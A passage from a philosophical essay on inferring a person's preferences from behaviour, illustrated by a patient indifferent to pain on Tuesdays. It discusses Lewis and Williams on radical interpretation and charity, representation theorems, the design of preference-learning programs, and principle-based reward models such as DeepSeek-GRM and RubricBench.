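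With minutes as the only feature, the program models her as booking at random. If the designers allowed a liking for pain, the best fit would be absurd. It would assign her a reward of about 0.03 for each minute and predict that she usually picks the longer session on Wednesday over the shorter one on Thursday. To explain her bookings without either result, the designers would have to assume she has a bias, such as a habit of accepting Tuesday when the page offers it by default.

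The lists in the middle two rows fit equally well but give opposite predictions about whether she would choose an hour on Tuesday or ten minutes on Wednesday. In the third row, each minute lowers the reward by 0.22 on any day and the lift raises it by 6.59. The hour on Tuesday then has a reward of −6.59 and the ten minutes on Wednesday a reward of −2.20, so the model predicts odds of 81 to 1 that she would choose Wednesday. With the list that separates Tuesday's minutes, and her fitted weights of 0 and 0.22, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 that she would choose the hour on Tuesday.

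If her whole history is a feature, every week is a new situation with its own rewards, and even the eight weeks in which she chose Wednesday become weeks in which she preferred Wednesday. Almost nothing she could do would then count as a mistake. This works like the reward function that makes any policy optimal by rewarding whatever the person does, and it has the same effect as splitting every outcome in Maurice's choices.

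A choice can also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the guest who chooses between pieces of fruit follows her pattern nine times out of ten. Each fruit is then chosen 90% of the time in one of its comparisons and 10% of the time in the other. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives all three fruits the same score, and predicts that she is equally likely to choose either fruit in any pair. If we add a penalty for leaving the host with the smaller of two apples, the model fits her choices perfectly. The big apple then scores 2.2 above the orange, the orange scores 2.2 above the small apple, and the penalty is 6.6. A standard reward model for a language model scores each answer separately, so it can't represent a judgement that depends on which other answer was available.

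Designers may leave the weekday out of the feature list because they think patients don't respond to it, or because they think patients shouldn't. The first reason is a guess about behaviour, which bookings could prove wrong. The second is a requirement of indifference. If designers build it into the feature list and the patient is indifferent to Tuesday's pain, the program will record her preference as noise and nobody at the hospital will find out about it. It would be better to include the weekday when inferring what she prefers, and to raise any objection when deciding whether to act on her preference.

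Including every detail also affects the verdict. Adding the weekday, the lift, the nurse and the other sessions on offer makes the fit more likely to capture what she cares about, but it also gives the program more ways to interpret a slip as a preference. The designers therefore have to decide which of her possible mistakes the program should be able to detect.

### What a formal check can find

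Once someone has fixed a feature list, choices can fail a formal check of coherence. The eighty bookings barely test the list that counts Tuesday's minutes separately, because two weights can match almost any pair of frequencies. Adding weeks with an hour-long Tuesday session would test it properly. If the patient then chose ten minutes on Wednesday 81 times as often as the hour on Tuesday, no weights on those two features could fit all three kinds of week.

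The hospital would then know that her choices don't fit its description, but not which to correct. It could conclude that she chooses badly when a session is very long, or it could add the sister's car to the features. As Mamou points out, an observer who never has to defend the description can always attribute the mismatch to it and continue to treat the person as rational.

Requiring a description to predict bookings that the program hasn't seen would limit this somewhat. The whole-history list would fail, because a separate reward for every past week doesn't predict next week's booking. The lift would pass if the patient booked Wednesday whenever her sister was free to drive her that day. But the weekday would also pass if she were like Parfit's hedonist, since it would predict her bookings better than anything else. Accurate predictions would show that she responds to the day of the week,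 but not whether she has any reason to.

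## Should an interpreter assume that people want reasonable things?

A nurse who sees the patient book an hour of pain on a Tuesday will probably look for a sensible explanation, such as a relative offering a lift that day, before she concludes that the patient doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. She is following the principle of charity, which is to prefer, among the interpretations that fit someone's behaviour, those that make the person more reasonable. One defence of charity is that most people are fairly reasonable, so charitable interpretations are usually true. The philosopher David Lewis defended it more ambitiously, arguing that charity is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires at all.

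### Finding a mind in the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his brain works and how he would behave in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out from these facts alone what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis cared less about how anyone could do this than about what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another.

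Two of Lewis's principles matter most here. The rationalisation principle requires the interpreter to give Karl beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. As Elliott (2021) explains in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, if Karl's arm goes up, for example, raising it should have at least as much expected utility for him as anything else he could have done. The principle of charity requires the interpreter to give Karl beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with his history.

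Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, showed why the interpreter needs more than a fit with behaviour. He simplified Karl into someone who has a probability and a value for every possible world (a complete way things could be). Karl updates the probabilities when he gets evidence, then does whatever has the highest expected value. Two worlds are equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. His choices depend only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the average value within it. An interpreter can therefore swap the probabilities and values between two equivalent worlds without changing what Karl would do after any evidence.

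Suppose the patient signs a form that gives her unused appointments to a stranger, and that she will never find out what happens to him. Two interpretations explain why she signs:

| What happens to the stranger | Kind interpretation: probability | Kind interpretation: value | Cruel interpretation: probability | Cruel interpretation: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He recovers | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
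| He gets worse | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |

Signing has an expected value of 9 whether the patient wants to help the stranger and expects signing to help him, or wants to harm him and expects it to harm him. Armstrong and Mindermann reversed a person's reward function and her planner together, which left her behaviour unchanged. Here the interpreter already knows that the patient maximises expected value, but still can't tell whether she is kind, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same choice.

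The rival interpretations don't have to be mirror images. Elliott gives an example with three equivalent worlds, whose average value for Karl is 7 under the reasonable interpretation and under both of its rivals:

| World | Reasonable: probability, value | Altered: probability, value | Swapped: probability, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 7 | 0.3, 9 |
| 2 | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 7 | 0.2, 6 |
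| 3 | 0.3, 9 | 0, 5 | 0.1, 3 |

The probabilities add up to 0.6 because the remaining worlds have the rest.

Examining Karl's brain might help a little. If the interpreter could identify which brain states are Karl's beliefs and which are his values, the interpreter could ask what would happen if they occurred in other combinations. The reasonable beliefs with the altered values give an average of 6, while the altered beliefs with the reasonable values give 4.5, so the two interpretations might predict different behaviour. But this test can't distinguish the reasonable interpretation from the swapped one, because exchanging the labels of worlds 1 and 3 turns one into the other.

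### A basic desire for long life

Lewis concluded that the interpreter also needs charity, and should look for attitudes that are "reasonable for one who has lived the life that he has lived". These can include mistaken beliefs. If the booking page had always shown the patient the wrong session lengths, a charitable interpreter would assume that she believed them.

Lewis thinks charity favours attitudes such as "a basic desire for long life". He contrasts this with a strange alternative, a desire to live long if one was born between Tuesday and Sunday, but to live for an even number of weeks if born on a Monday. A woman who is certain that she was born on a Thursday would act the same way with either desire, but a charitable interpreter would attribute the ordinary one to her. The interpreter would also take people to believe that things are green rather than "grue", a philosophers' term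 for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise.

Lewis objects to the Monday desire because it involves a very unnatural property. Natural properties, in his sense, are those that make things resemble each other and affect what those things cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, and he thinks that more natural properties are more eligible to be what someone believes in or wants.

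A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrates this. "Quadding" two numbers gives the same answer as adding them if both are below some large limit, and otherwise gives 5. A child whose sums all stay below the limit could be adding or quadding. Lewis thinks she is adding, because adding is doing the same thing each time, while quadding involves an exception. Addition "can win by default," he writes, and she could intend to quadd only if she had said or thought something that fits quadding better.

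So charity, as Lewis understands it, is a presumption that evidence can overturn. The ordinary desire can explain everything the woman with the Monday desire does. But the patient's exception for Tuesdays affects what she books, and she has told a nurse that pain on a future Tuesday doesn't matter to her. An interpreter who follows Lewis can therefore accept that the patient has this preference.

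A natural desire can also be unreasonable. The kind and cruel interpretations of the form involve the same properties, and Caligula's desire that others suffer is about as natural as a desire that they be happy. Lewis can exclude the cruel interpretation only by judging which desires are reasonable. He recognises that charity covers more than naturalness but, as Elliott points out, does not explain in much detail what charity requires.

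For Lewis, part of what it is to want something is that the best overall interpretation of a person assigns them that desire. He counts charity among the standards that make an interpretation best, and he thinks the problem of interpretation has no solution without such a standard. He insists that charity is neither a discovery about human psychology nor a bold assumption that people make about each other without evidence.

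In his notes to the 1974 paper's reprint in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) also corrected the impression that an interpreter should consider Karl in isolation. He compared Karl to a defective calculator of a mass-produced model in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. The defective calculator can be in that state, and so store that number, even though the state doesn't have its usual effects there. Similarly, Karl's desires depend on the best scheme for interpreting people in general. A person could have a desire that the best interpretation of her alone would not include, as long as such cases are exceptional.

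### The most rational interpretation

Robert Williams (2021) makes reasonableness more central than Lewis did. In his theory, set out in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, perceptions and intentions get their content from biological functions, much as a metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because its function is to bend as the temperature changes. Beliefs and desires can't get their content in this simple way, because people can have false beliefs and unsatisfied desires without anything in them malfunctioning. Williams proposes that the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, both substantively and structurally, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act.

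Pautz (2021) illustrates the difference with Sally, an early human without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing that a tomato is there and wanting to eat it, or as believing that a chunk of mud is there and wanting to eat mud. Both interpretations make her structurally rational, since picking the object is a good way to get what she wants. But she can see something red and round and has no reason to want mud, so on Williams's theory she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it. Anscombe doubted that we could understand a man who just wanted a saucer of mud. Williams can explain why an interpreter would avoid attributing that desire if another interpretation fits.

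Williams appeals to substantive rationality because of what he calls the bubble puzzle. A person's perceptions and actions always concern a limited region around her, the bubble. Chalmers explains in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that an interpreter who knows the content of all her perceptions and actions can still rearrange what she supposedly believes and wants about everything outside the bubble. In one version of the puzzle, she has almost no confidence in events outside the bubble and doesn't care about them.

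Suppose the patient sends money to flood victims abroad. The obvious interpretation is that she believes they need food and wants them to have it. On a bubble interpretation, she doubts that anyone is there and wants only to press a button and see a receipt. Her action serves her ends equally well on both interpretations. But she has plenty of evidence that other countries exist, and no reason to want the receipt for its own sake, so she is much less rational on the bubble interpretation.

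Chalmers thinks Williams could solve the puzzle with perception alone. If Sally can see that two objects are a metre apart, the part of her thought that represents this distance could get its content from what she sees. She could then think about something 200 metres away by putting metres end to end, even if her bubble extends only 100 metres.

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that perception may not determine even what "a metre apart" means. A substitute relation could hold between exactly the same things as "a metre apart" inside the bubble, but between different things outside it. Sally's perceptual state has the function of responding to objects a metre apart. But everything that caused this state in her or her ancestors also stood in the substitute relation, so the state seems to have the function of responding to that too. Williams accepts that a richer theory of perception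 might exclude the substitute, but he prefers to keep the theory simple and use substantive rationality to exclude it.

Chalmers's observation that completely amoral people are easy to imagine and interpret is more relevant to the patient. He finds it only slightly harder to imagine people who don't learn from experience, but much harder to imagine people who reject the simplest deductions or avoid the means to their own ends. He takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more than morality or induction in determining what people believe and desire. The patient's case supports his point, since her indifference to pain on Tuesdays is easy to describe and we can predict what it would lead her to do.

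Williams's theory allows for such people, because his rule chooses only among interpretations that fit a person's evidence and dispositions to act. If Caligula spends his life arranging for others to suffer, there may be no kinder interpretation that fits. A counterexample would need two people with the same evidence, dispositions and inner organisation, only one of whom has reasonable desires. The patient who signs the form and a cruel counterpart would be such a pair. Williams would have to deny that they could be alike in all these ways. That is less implausible than it sounds, because a real woman who hoped the stranger would get worse would probably be disposed to tell someone or look for news of him.

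### Pain and hidden facts

Pautz notes in Williams's favour that someone in horrible pain is apt to want it to stop, and that this doesn't seem to be a coincidence. Williams can explain it if pain gives a person a reason to want it to stop, and if the correct interpretation matches people's desires to their reasons unless their behaviour counts against this. This would help to explain why the patient wants relief during her Tuesday session. But she isn't yet in pain on Monday, so it doesn't show that she must care then about Tuesday's pain.

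Pautz also thinks that Williams neglects consciousness. When Sally looks at a tomato, it consciously seems to her that something red and round is there, and Pautz thinks this experience is enough to give her a reason to believe it. An exact physical duplicate of her would have the same experience and the same reason, whatever its history. Williams replies that if a duplicate formed by chance in a world with no other living things, nothing in it would have a function, so its experiences would give it no reasons. If Pautz is right, an interpreter of the patient would need to know how Tuesday's pain feels to her, as well as what usually causes it.

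Pautz also objects that Williams's account makes belief depend on facts a person could never notice. Williams had required each of a person's beliefs to correspond to a separate internal state. Pautz imagines a twin with the same experiences and dispositions whose brain is a network that doesn't divide up in this way. The requirement implies that the twin has no beliefs, which seems absurd. Williams concedes this and drops the requirement. But he still holds that inner workings matter, because a creature whose behaviour came from an enormous table of stored responses would be "as dumb as a toaster", even if it had all of Sally's experiences.

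Pautz and Williams also disagree about thoughts that seem to need language. Pautz claims Sally could never believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Williams thinks she could if she had a good enough memory. He imagines a creature without language that remembers each sheep entering a pen and closes the gate after the eleventh. A creature with a vastly greater memory could make similar judgements about much larger numbers.

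### Could preferences alone reveal beliefs and desires?

An interpreter might hope to avoid judgements about reasonableness by using decision theory's representation theorems, which derive a person's utilities from her preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Other theorems start from preferences alone and derive her probabilities too. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem would give an interpreter of Karl what she needs, because each one leaves his beliefs open, applies to nobody, or requires information that she can't get from the physical facts.

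The theorem that Lewis mentioned, which Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, leaves beliefs open. In this theory, a person ranks propositions by how much she would like to learn that they are true. Her ranking determines at most the product of each proposition's probability and utility. For example, these two interpretations of the patient give her the same preferences:

| | Her treatment works | Her sister visits |
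|---|---|---|
| First interpretation: probability × utility | 0.30 × 2.00 | 0.35 × 1.00 |
| Second interpretation: probability × utility | 0.54 × 1.11 | 0.49 × 0.71 |
| Product on either interpretation | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The second interpretation comes from multiplying every probability by 1 + 0.4u, where u is the proposition's original utility, and dividing every utility by the same factor. Jeffrey gives a proposition certain to be true a utility of 0. As long as every other utility is above −2.5, the new probabilities still obey the laws of probability, and the new utilities rank everything in the same order. But on the first interpretation the patient thinks the visit is more likely than the cure, and on the second the patient thinks it is less likely.

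Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that naturalness doesn't help here, since neither set of probabilities is more natural than the other. In principle, the interpreter could use charity to choose the set that better matches her evidence, but he would need to know what evidence she has and what she believed before she got it, and these are among the things he is trying to find out.

Leonard Savage's theorem does give unique probabilities, but only for someone with preferences about acts that nobody could perform, a condition that real people don't come close to meeting. In the simplest version, for every possible consequence there must be an act that brings it about whatever happens. If Karl thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, he must therefore have preferences about an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

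Other theorems derive unique probabilities from more information. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions a person believes more strongly, which are part of what the interpreter wanted to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". But no choice of dinner reveals which of these conditionals a person would rather learn is true.

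Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the difficulty is general, because a theory that applies to ordinary people has to make assumptions too weak to determine what those people believe and desire. They don't claim to show that no better theorem could exist.

Elliott agrees that representation theorems can't tell us what Karl believes and desires, but he thinks Lewis's theory never required them to. The theorems rely on facts about what Karl would choose from any set of options, while Lewis's interpreter knows only what Karl does and what he would do if he had different evidence. Elliott also doubts that choices from artificial sets of options reveal someone's actual preferences. Suppose Karl ranks a hundred options, and we ask what he would do if only his 83rd and 84th favourites were available. He would have to believe that nearly everything he can normally do had become impossible, and his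 other beliefs might change so much that his choice would reveal little about his present preferences. The same concern applies to a lesser extent in the hospital, since a patient who suddenly sees only two appointments may conclude that the clinic is closing.

Elliott later defends Lewis in *Radical Misinterpretation*, arguing that many critics attack a stronger theory than the one Lewis held. Lewis thought that ordinary psychology "credits us with a modicum of rationality" and that our mental states only have to fit it well enough, so people can have beliefs and desires without being ideally rational. Elliott also explains that, for Lewis, we assign contents to mental states much as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of how the states relate to each other. Where several assignments do this equally well, Lewis was often willing to say that there is no further fact about which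 is correct.

This makes Savage's demanding conditions less of a problem for Lewis. It doesn't fully answer the example of the visit and the cure, because the patient presumably does think one is more likely than the other. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that Lewis responded to such severe indeterminacy by saying that we must not yet have found all the constraints. If no theorem can supply the missing constraints, the interpreter has to rely more on charity.

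### What charity can hide

Some such principle seems unavoidable in everyday life. A nurse may assume that the patient dislikes pain but keeps to defaults, even though the reversed account fits the same bookings. She is then relying on an idea of what people want that she didn't get from those bookings.

Charity can also hide an unreasonable preference that someone really has. A valuable lift from her sister would explain the patient's eighty bookings exactly as well as indifference to Tuesday's pain would, so a charitable program would infer the lift. If she then regularly chose an hour on Tuesday over ten minutes on Wednesday, a lift worth thirty minutes of pain could no longer explain her bookings. The program could infer instead that the longest sessions have the best nurse and, if that turned out to be false, that Tuesday's ward has a nicer view. Each explanation makes her choices look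 reasonable, and an interpreter who always finds another one will never recognise someone like Parfit's hedonist.

Lewis's treatment of quadding suggests a limit to the presumption in favour of the ordinary interpretation. He imagines someone who decides to take up quadding to tease philosophers, and explicitly tells himself so. The ordinary interpretation then fits him badly enough to defeat the presumption. The patient has done something similar by explaining to the nurse why she is indifferent. She could be joking or confused, but the nurse can check by talking to her again.

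There is also more than one way to interpret a person as reasonable. Suppose the hospital sends the patient a letter that lists the length of every session, and she keeps booking the hour-long session on Tuesday. She may dislike pain as most people do but still believe, for no good reason, that Wednesday's session lasts two hours. Or she may believe the letter and not mind Tuesday's pain. To decide which of these makes her more rational overall, an interpreter has to weigh a bad belief against a strange desire, and the general principle of charity doesn't determine how.

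The answer may depend on who is interpreting. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that on the ordinary understanding of charity, three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person differently. For example, if a man refuses painkillers on Fridays, a religious nurse may infer that he is offering up his pain, while a secular nurse may infer that he wants a clear head for the weekend. Each nurse has attributed a motive that she finds reasonable, but he may have neither motive.

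Williams can say that the correct interpretation depends on what is actually rational, not on what an interpreter considers rational. But the nurses can apply this standard only by relying on their own opinions about what is rational. They would also first have to settle part of the argument over future-Tuesday indifference. A follower of Hume would say that the patient's preference isn't substantively irrational, so the nurse wouldn't make her seem more rational by attributing her bookings to her sister's car.

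### True by charity, or probable?

Whether charity can go wrong depends partly on why we accept it. If we accept it because most people are observed to be fairly reasonable, it rests on ordinary evidence. If a survey found that a tenth of the hospital's patients didn't mind pain on some particular day of the week, the nurse should become less confident that this patient's bookings have a more sensible explanation. Even without such a survey, she could be wrong about any individual.

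On Lewis's view, charity is part of what makes an interpretation true. If two interpretations fit all the physical facts equally well, including everything the person would do in other circumstances, then the more reasonable one is correct, and there is no hidden desire that the interpreter has missed. Someone who thinks a desire is a further inner fact will disagree, because charity could then lead us to the wrong interpretation even if we knew all of the person's dispositions.

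But even if Lewis is right, his argument gives the nurse little help with her patient. The eighty bookings are a tiny part of the physical facts, and a fuller record might well support the unreasonable interpretation. Lewis also applies his principles to people in general, which guarantees at most that very strange desires are exceptional. The nurse would need to study patients to find out whether one in a hundred or one in a million has such desires. So it would be a mistake to infer that this patient is very likely to be reasonable just because people must be mostly reasonable.

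### Charity and normative assumptions

The principle of charity resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. In both cases, an observer who knows all of someone's behaviour must still choose between interpretations that attribute opposite desires to them. Choosing the most natural interpretation fails in much the same way as choosing the simplest, since wanting pain is about as natural, in Lewis's sense, as wanting to avoid it.

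The comparison is weaker for the degenerate accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. Lewis has a good reason to reject the account in which the patient wants nothing, because he defines desires by their typical causes and effects. If some state inside her combines with her beliefs to make her avoid Wednesdays, that state is a good candidate for a desire to avoid them. The reversed account, in which she loves pain but always does what she least wants, looks like a misuse of the word "want".

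A reward function in a computer program doesn't have to meet these conditions. The program's designers can label any list of numbers as the patient's rewards and pair it with any planner, and the program will act on the result. They can borrow Lewis's reasons for excluding the degenerate accounts, but they have to build that exclusion into the program. They also choose their own normative assumptions, and can choose badly, whereas Lewis's theory fixes which principles make an attribution true.

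Normative assumptions also have a different purpose from Lewis's principles, which concern what the patient believes and wants. The hospital wants to know which of her bookings were mistakes so that it can help her. An interpreter could get her beliefs and desires exactly right without knowing whether a program should correct her bookings. For example, he might establish that she wants to keep her Tuesday bookings and also wants to be someone who minds pain equally on every day. The program would still need an assumption about which desire to serve.

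The biggest difference is how much the interpreter knows. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and uses charity to choose between the interpretations those facts leave open. The hospital would use charity to fill in what eighty bookings leave out, and a charitable guess could be wrong for an ordinary reason, such as the patient's sister not owning a car.

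## How could a learning system check a fit against reasons?

Suppose the hospital's program has fitted a reward function to its patient's eighty bookings, and the function gives Tuesday's pain a weight of zero. The designers don't want the program to fill her Tuesdays with hour-long sessions on that basis alone. They could give reward functions like this one a low prior probability, so that the program infers them only from strong evidence. They could filter them out completely. Or they could leave the fit alone and have the program ask the patient about any result that looks unreasonable.

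Each design needs a rule, such as "a minute of pain counts the same on every day", for picking out suspicious reward functions. The rule is a normative assumption, so her bookings can't establish it. The designs differ mainly in how much harm the rule does if it is wrong about her.

### A prior, a filter or a question

If every minute of pain lowers her reward by 0.22, a fixed benefit of 6.59 on Tuesdays, such as the lift from her sister, explains the eighty bookings exactly as well as indifference to Tuesday's pain. The bookings therefore don't change the odds between the two explanations. Suppose the designers start with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the lift, a number chosen only for illustration. A hospital could estimate the actual odds by interviewing patients with similar bookings.

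The program now offers her sixty minutes on Tuesday or ten on Wednesday. She books Tuesday with a probability of 0.90 if she is indifferent to its pain, but only 1/82 if she has a lift. Suppose she books Tuesday. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of indifference become

(1/50) × 0.90 / (1/82) ≈ 1.5

One booking moved the odds from 50 to 1 against indifference to about 1.5 to 1 in favour. A second would move them to about 109 to 1 in favour. Even if the designers had started at a million to one against, four such bookings in a row would have shifted the odds in favour of indifference.

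With a filter, the probability of indifference stays at zero however many hours she books. The program has to explain her choices in some other way, which can make the rest of the fit less accurate. Suppose the hospital adds forty weeks that offer the hour on Tuesday or ten minutes on Wednesday, and she books Tuesday in 36 of them. If the filter requires the penalty per minute to be at least as large on Tuesdays as on other days, the best remaining fit has a penalty of 0.07 per minute on every day and a fixed benefit of 5.1 for Tuesdays. This fit implies that she minds pain on ordinary days only a third as much as before, although nothing about those days has changed. It predicts that she will choose ten minutes on Thursday over twenty on Wednesday 67% of the time, but she does so 90% of the time.

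Designers can also misuse a prior. A low prior probability for indifference is a claim that few patients are indifferent, which a survey could check. If the designers lower it further because they disapprove of indifference, the program will report to the nurse that the patient probably has a lift when the evidence suggests otherwise.

The advantage of a question is clearest in the program's next booking. After the first hour-long booking, the probability that she is indifferent is about 60%. If she is, another hour on Tuesday spares her ten minutes of ordinary pain. If she has a lift, that hour is worse for her than Wednesday's session by the equivalent of twenty minutes of that pain. Since 0.6 × 10 is less than 0.4 × 20, a program designed only to maximise her reward should still book Wednesday, even though indifference is now the more likely explanation.

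A question that resolved the uncertainty would save her about six minutes of pain on average. Before that booking, when the odds were 50 to 1, it would have saved her about twelve seconds. So this program should ask when the odds are fairly close and a wrong guess would hurt her. If its rule is wrong about her, she answers one unnecessary question, whereas a filter using the same rule would misdescribe her for as long as she is a patient.

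The calculation allows for only two explanations, the lift and indifference to the pain. But she might also book the hour because she habitually accepts whatever the page offers by default, so the program shouldn't conclude from one or two surprising bookings that she doesn't mind the pain. They are better evidence that the explanation it had rated most likely is wrong.

### Sedation on Tuesdays

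Now suppose an anaesthetist works at the hospital only on Tuesdays and sedates the patient so that she feels nothing. She may mind every minute of pain she feels and still sensibly book an hour of treatment on Tuesday over ten minutes on Wednesday. The feature the designers called "minutes of pain" actually measured minutes of treatment, so her correct weights on it are 0 on Tuesdays and 0.22 on other days. Someone who feels Tuesday's pain and doesn't care about it would have the same weights.

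These two explanations predict the same bookings for sessions of every length. As long as sedation always comes with Tuesdays and never with other days, no choice can separate them. The table gives the probability that she picks Tuesday over ten minutes on Wednesday, including in two kinds of week that the hospital doesn't currently offer:

| Explanation | An hour on Tuesday | Thirty minutes on Tuesday, no lift | Thirty minutes on Tuesday, no sedation |
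|---|---|---|---|
| She feels Tuesday's pain and doesn't mind it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| She feels it and minds it, but has a lift | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| She feels nothing under sedation | 90% | 90% | 1% |

To get the evidence in the last column, the hospital would have to withhold sedation from someone who may need it. It would be far better to read her medical notes or ask her what Tuesdays are like.

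A filter on the weights would reject the correct answer here. The filter rests on the sound principle that a minute of pain she feels matters as much on a Tuesday as on any other day, but the designers mistakenly applied it to minutes she doesn't feel. To check a fit against reasons, a system therefore needs a description of the outcomes that includes the facts that could be reasons, and a list of weights may not include them.

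### Inferring one value from another

Some of those facts concern what else the person values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts by noting that people never get to show most of what they care about. For example, he has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he doesn't want one there. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample "the value generalization problem".

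His solution relies on the fact that people value many things as means to others. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. An observer who knows that she wants to avoid the flu, and that she believes the vaccine helps, can predict that she will want the vaccine. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can also reason backwards, to her wish to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx represents the value of an outcome o as

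V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the other outcomes x that o affects

where r(o) is the value she gives o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't, using her own beliefs about the probabilities.

Suppose the patient sings in a choir on Wednesday evenings, and choir is worth as much to her as avoiding 40 minutes of pain. An hour of treatment on Tuesday lowers her chance of being well enough to sing from 90% to 40%, which is as bad for her as 40 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 20 minutes of pain. Even if she gives Tuesday's pain no weight in itself, the hour is worse for her than ten minutes of treatment on Wednesday, provided Wednesday's session doesn't stop her from singing. The program could report this without claiming that her indifference is unreasonable.

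De Font-Reaulx thinks that inverse reinforcement learning misses this structure because it might treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. Methods that model an action's consequences can assign the reward to being free of flu instead. But choices alone may not show which step is rewarding, as with the trouble of arranging a Wednesday, so an observer would still need to know why Miriam went to the clinic.

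This approach tests whether a value fits with the person's other values and beliefs, but it accepts whatever she values for its own sake. If nothing else in the patient's life depends on Tuesday's pain, the program has no basis for rejecting her preference. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do about values that rest on a mistake, such as whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if he does so only because he falsely believes that it is harmless.

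### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't reveal someone's preferences without assumptions about their rationality. In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for finding suitable assumptions, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His central assumption is that preferences are in the small mental models people use to compare possibilities. For example, someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film pictures the film with and without the friend, and labels one picture as better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it leaves out nearly everything else in the world.

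The first stage of the agenda is to identify these partial preferences. The second is to combine them into a single utility function while respecting the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Default rules apply where she has no strong meta-preferences. For example, preferences about the world are added together. Preferences about the kind of person to be are more fragile, so Armstrong combines them in a way that tries not to lose too much of any one.

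For a patient like Parfit's hedonist, whose attitude changes at midnight, the default rule favours ten minutes of pain on Wednesday over an hour on Tuesday. Her Monday and Tuesday utilities add up to 0 − 60 = −60 for the hour and −10 − 10 = −20 for the ten minutes. The rule would favour the hour only if her Monday judgement had more than five sixths of the total weight. The synthesis can therefore reject the hour by using her own judgement during the pain. If a patient stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday, there would be no such judgement to use, and the synthesis would preserve her indifference unless one of her meta-preferences opposed it.

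Armstrong would rather accept a somewhat odd, untidy collection of preferences than lose valuable ones. He rejects the popular idea of refining preferences until they and the meta-preferences fully agree, partly because someone who ranked everything equally would reach that agreement very easily.

The first stage seems harder. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, even someone who could read Alice's brain would need to know which variable represented her chance of winning. The agenda similarly needs a way to tell which mental pictures a person has labelled as good, which Armstrong describes as the most important part of the project. In his interview, he sets out the plan but doesn't report any system that has carried it out.

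### Principles before scores

A program can also compare a choice with written reasons. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that preferences are easier to evaluate when they come with people's reasons for holding them. For example, a nurse can assess the statement "She books Tuesdays because her sister can drive her" but not a weight of zero.

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge which answers are less harmful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, credit this work with starting the use of principles with language models. Their own model, DeepSeek-GRM, reads a question and its candidate answers, then writes new principles for what a good answer to that question should do.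 It criticises each answer using those principles and then scores it from 1 to 10.

Before building it, they tested whether principles help existing models to pick the better answer. In one condition the model wrote its own principles. In another it used principles that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written, and the researchers kept only those that had led to the correct choice:

| Model and type of question | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
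|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, following instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

In three of the four rows, a model's own principles made its judgements slightly worse. The filtered principles improved them in every row, though some improvement was to be expected because the filter used the correct answers.

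Liu and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles. They sampled many judgements from a language model, discarded those that favoured the wrong answer, and trained on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model gave its highest score to the answer labelled best in the data and −1 otherwise. The trained model averaged 69.9% on a group of standard tests, compared with 67.5% for a version that skipped the principles. Adding up the scores from 32 judgements of each question raised the average to 71.0%, and using a second model to remove the weaker judgements first raised it to 72.8%.

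The principles therefore seem to help. But a conventional reward model that the researchers trained on compatible data averaged 68.6% without using any principles. On questions with checkable answers, it scored 66.7%, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM's single judgements.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how good such criteria are. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one might look better, for example because it was longer or more confident. Experts then wrote a rubric for each question, usually four to six yes-or-no checks. For instance, a walking tour for elderly visitors should have rest breaks, even if the request doesn't mention them. The experts wrote the checks without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't adjust them to suit an answer they liked.

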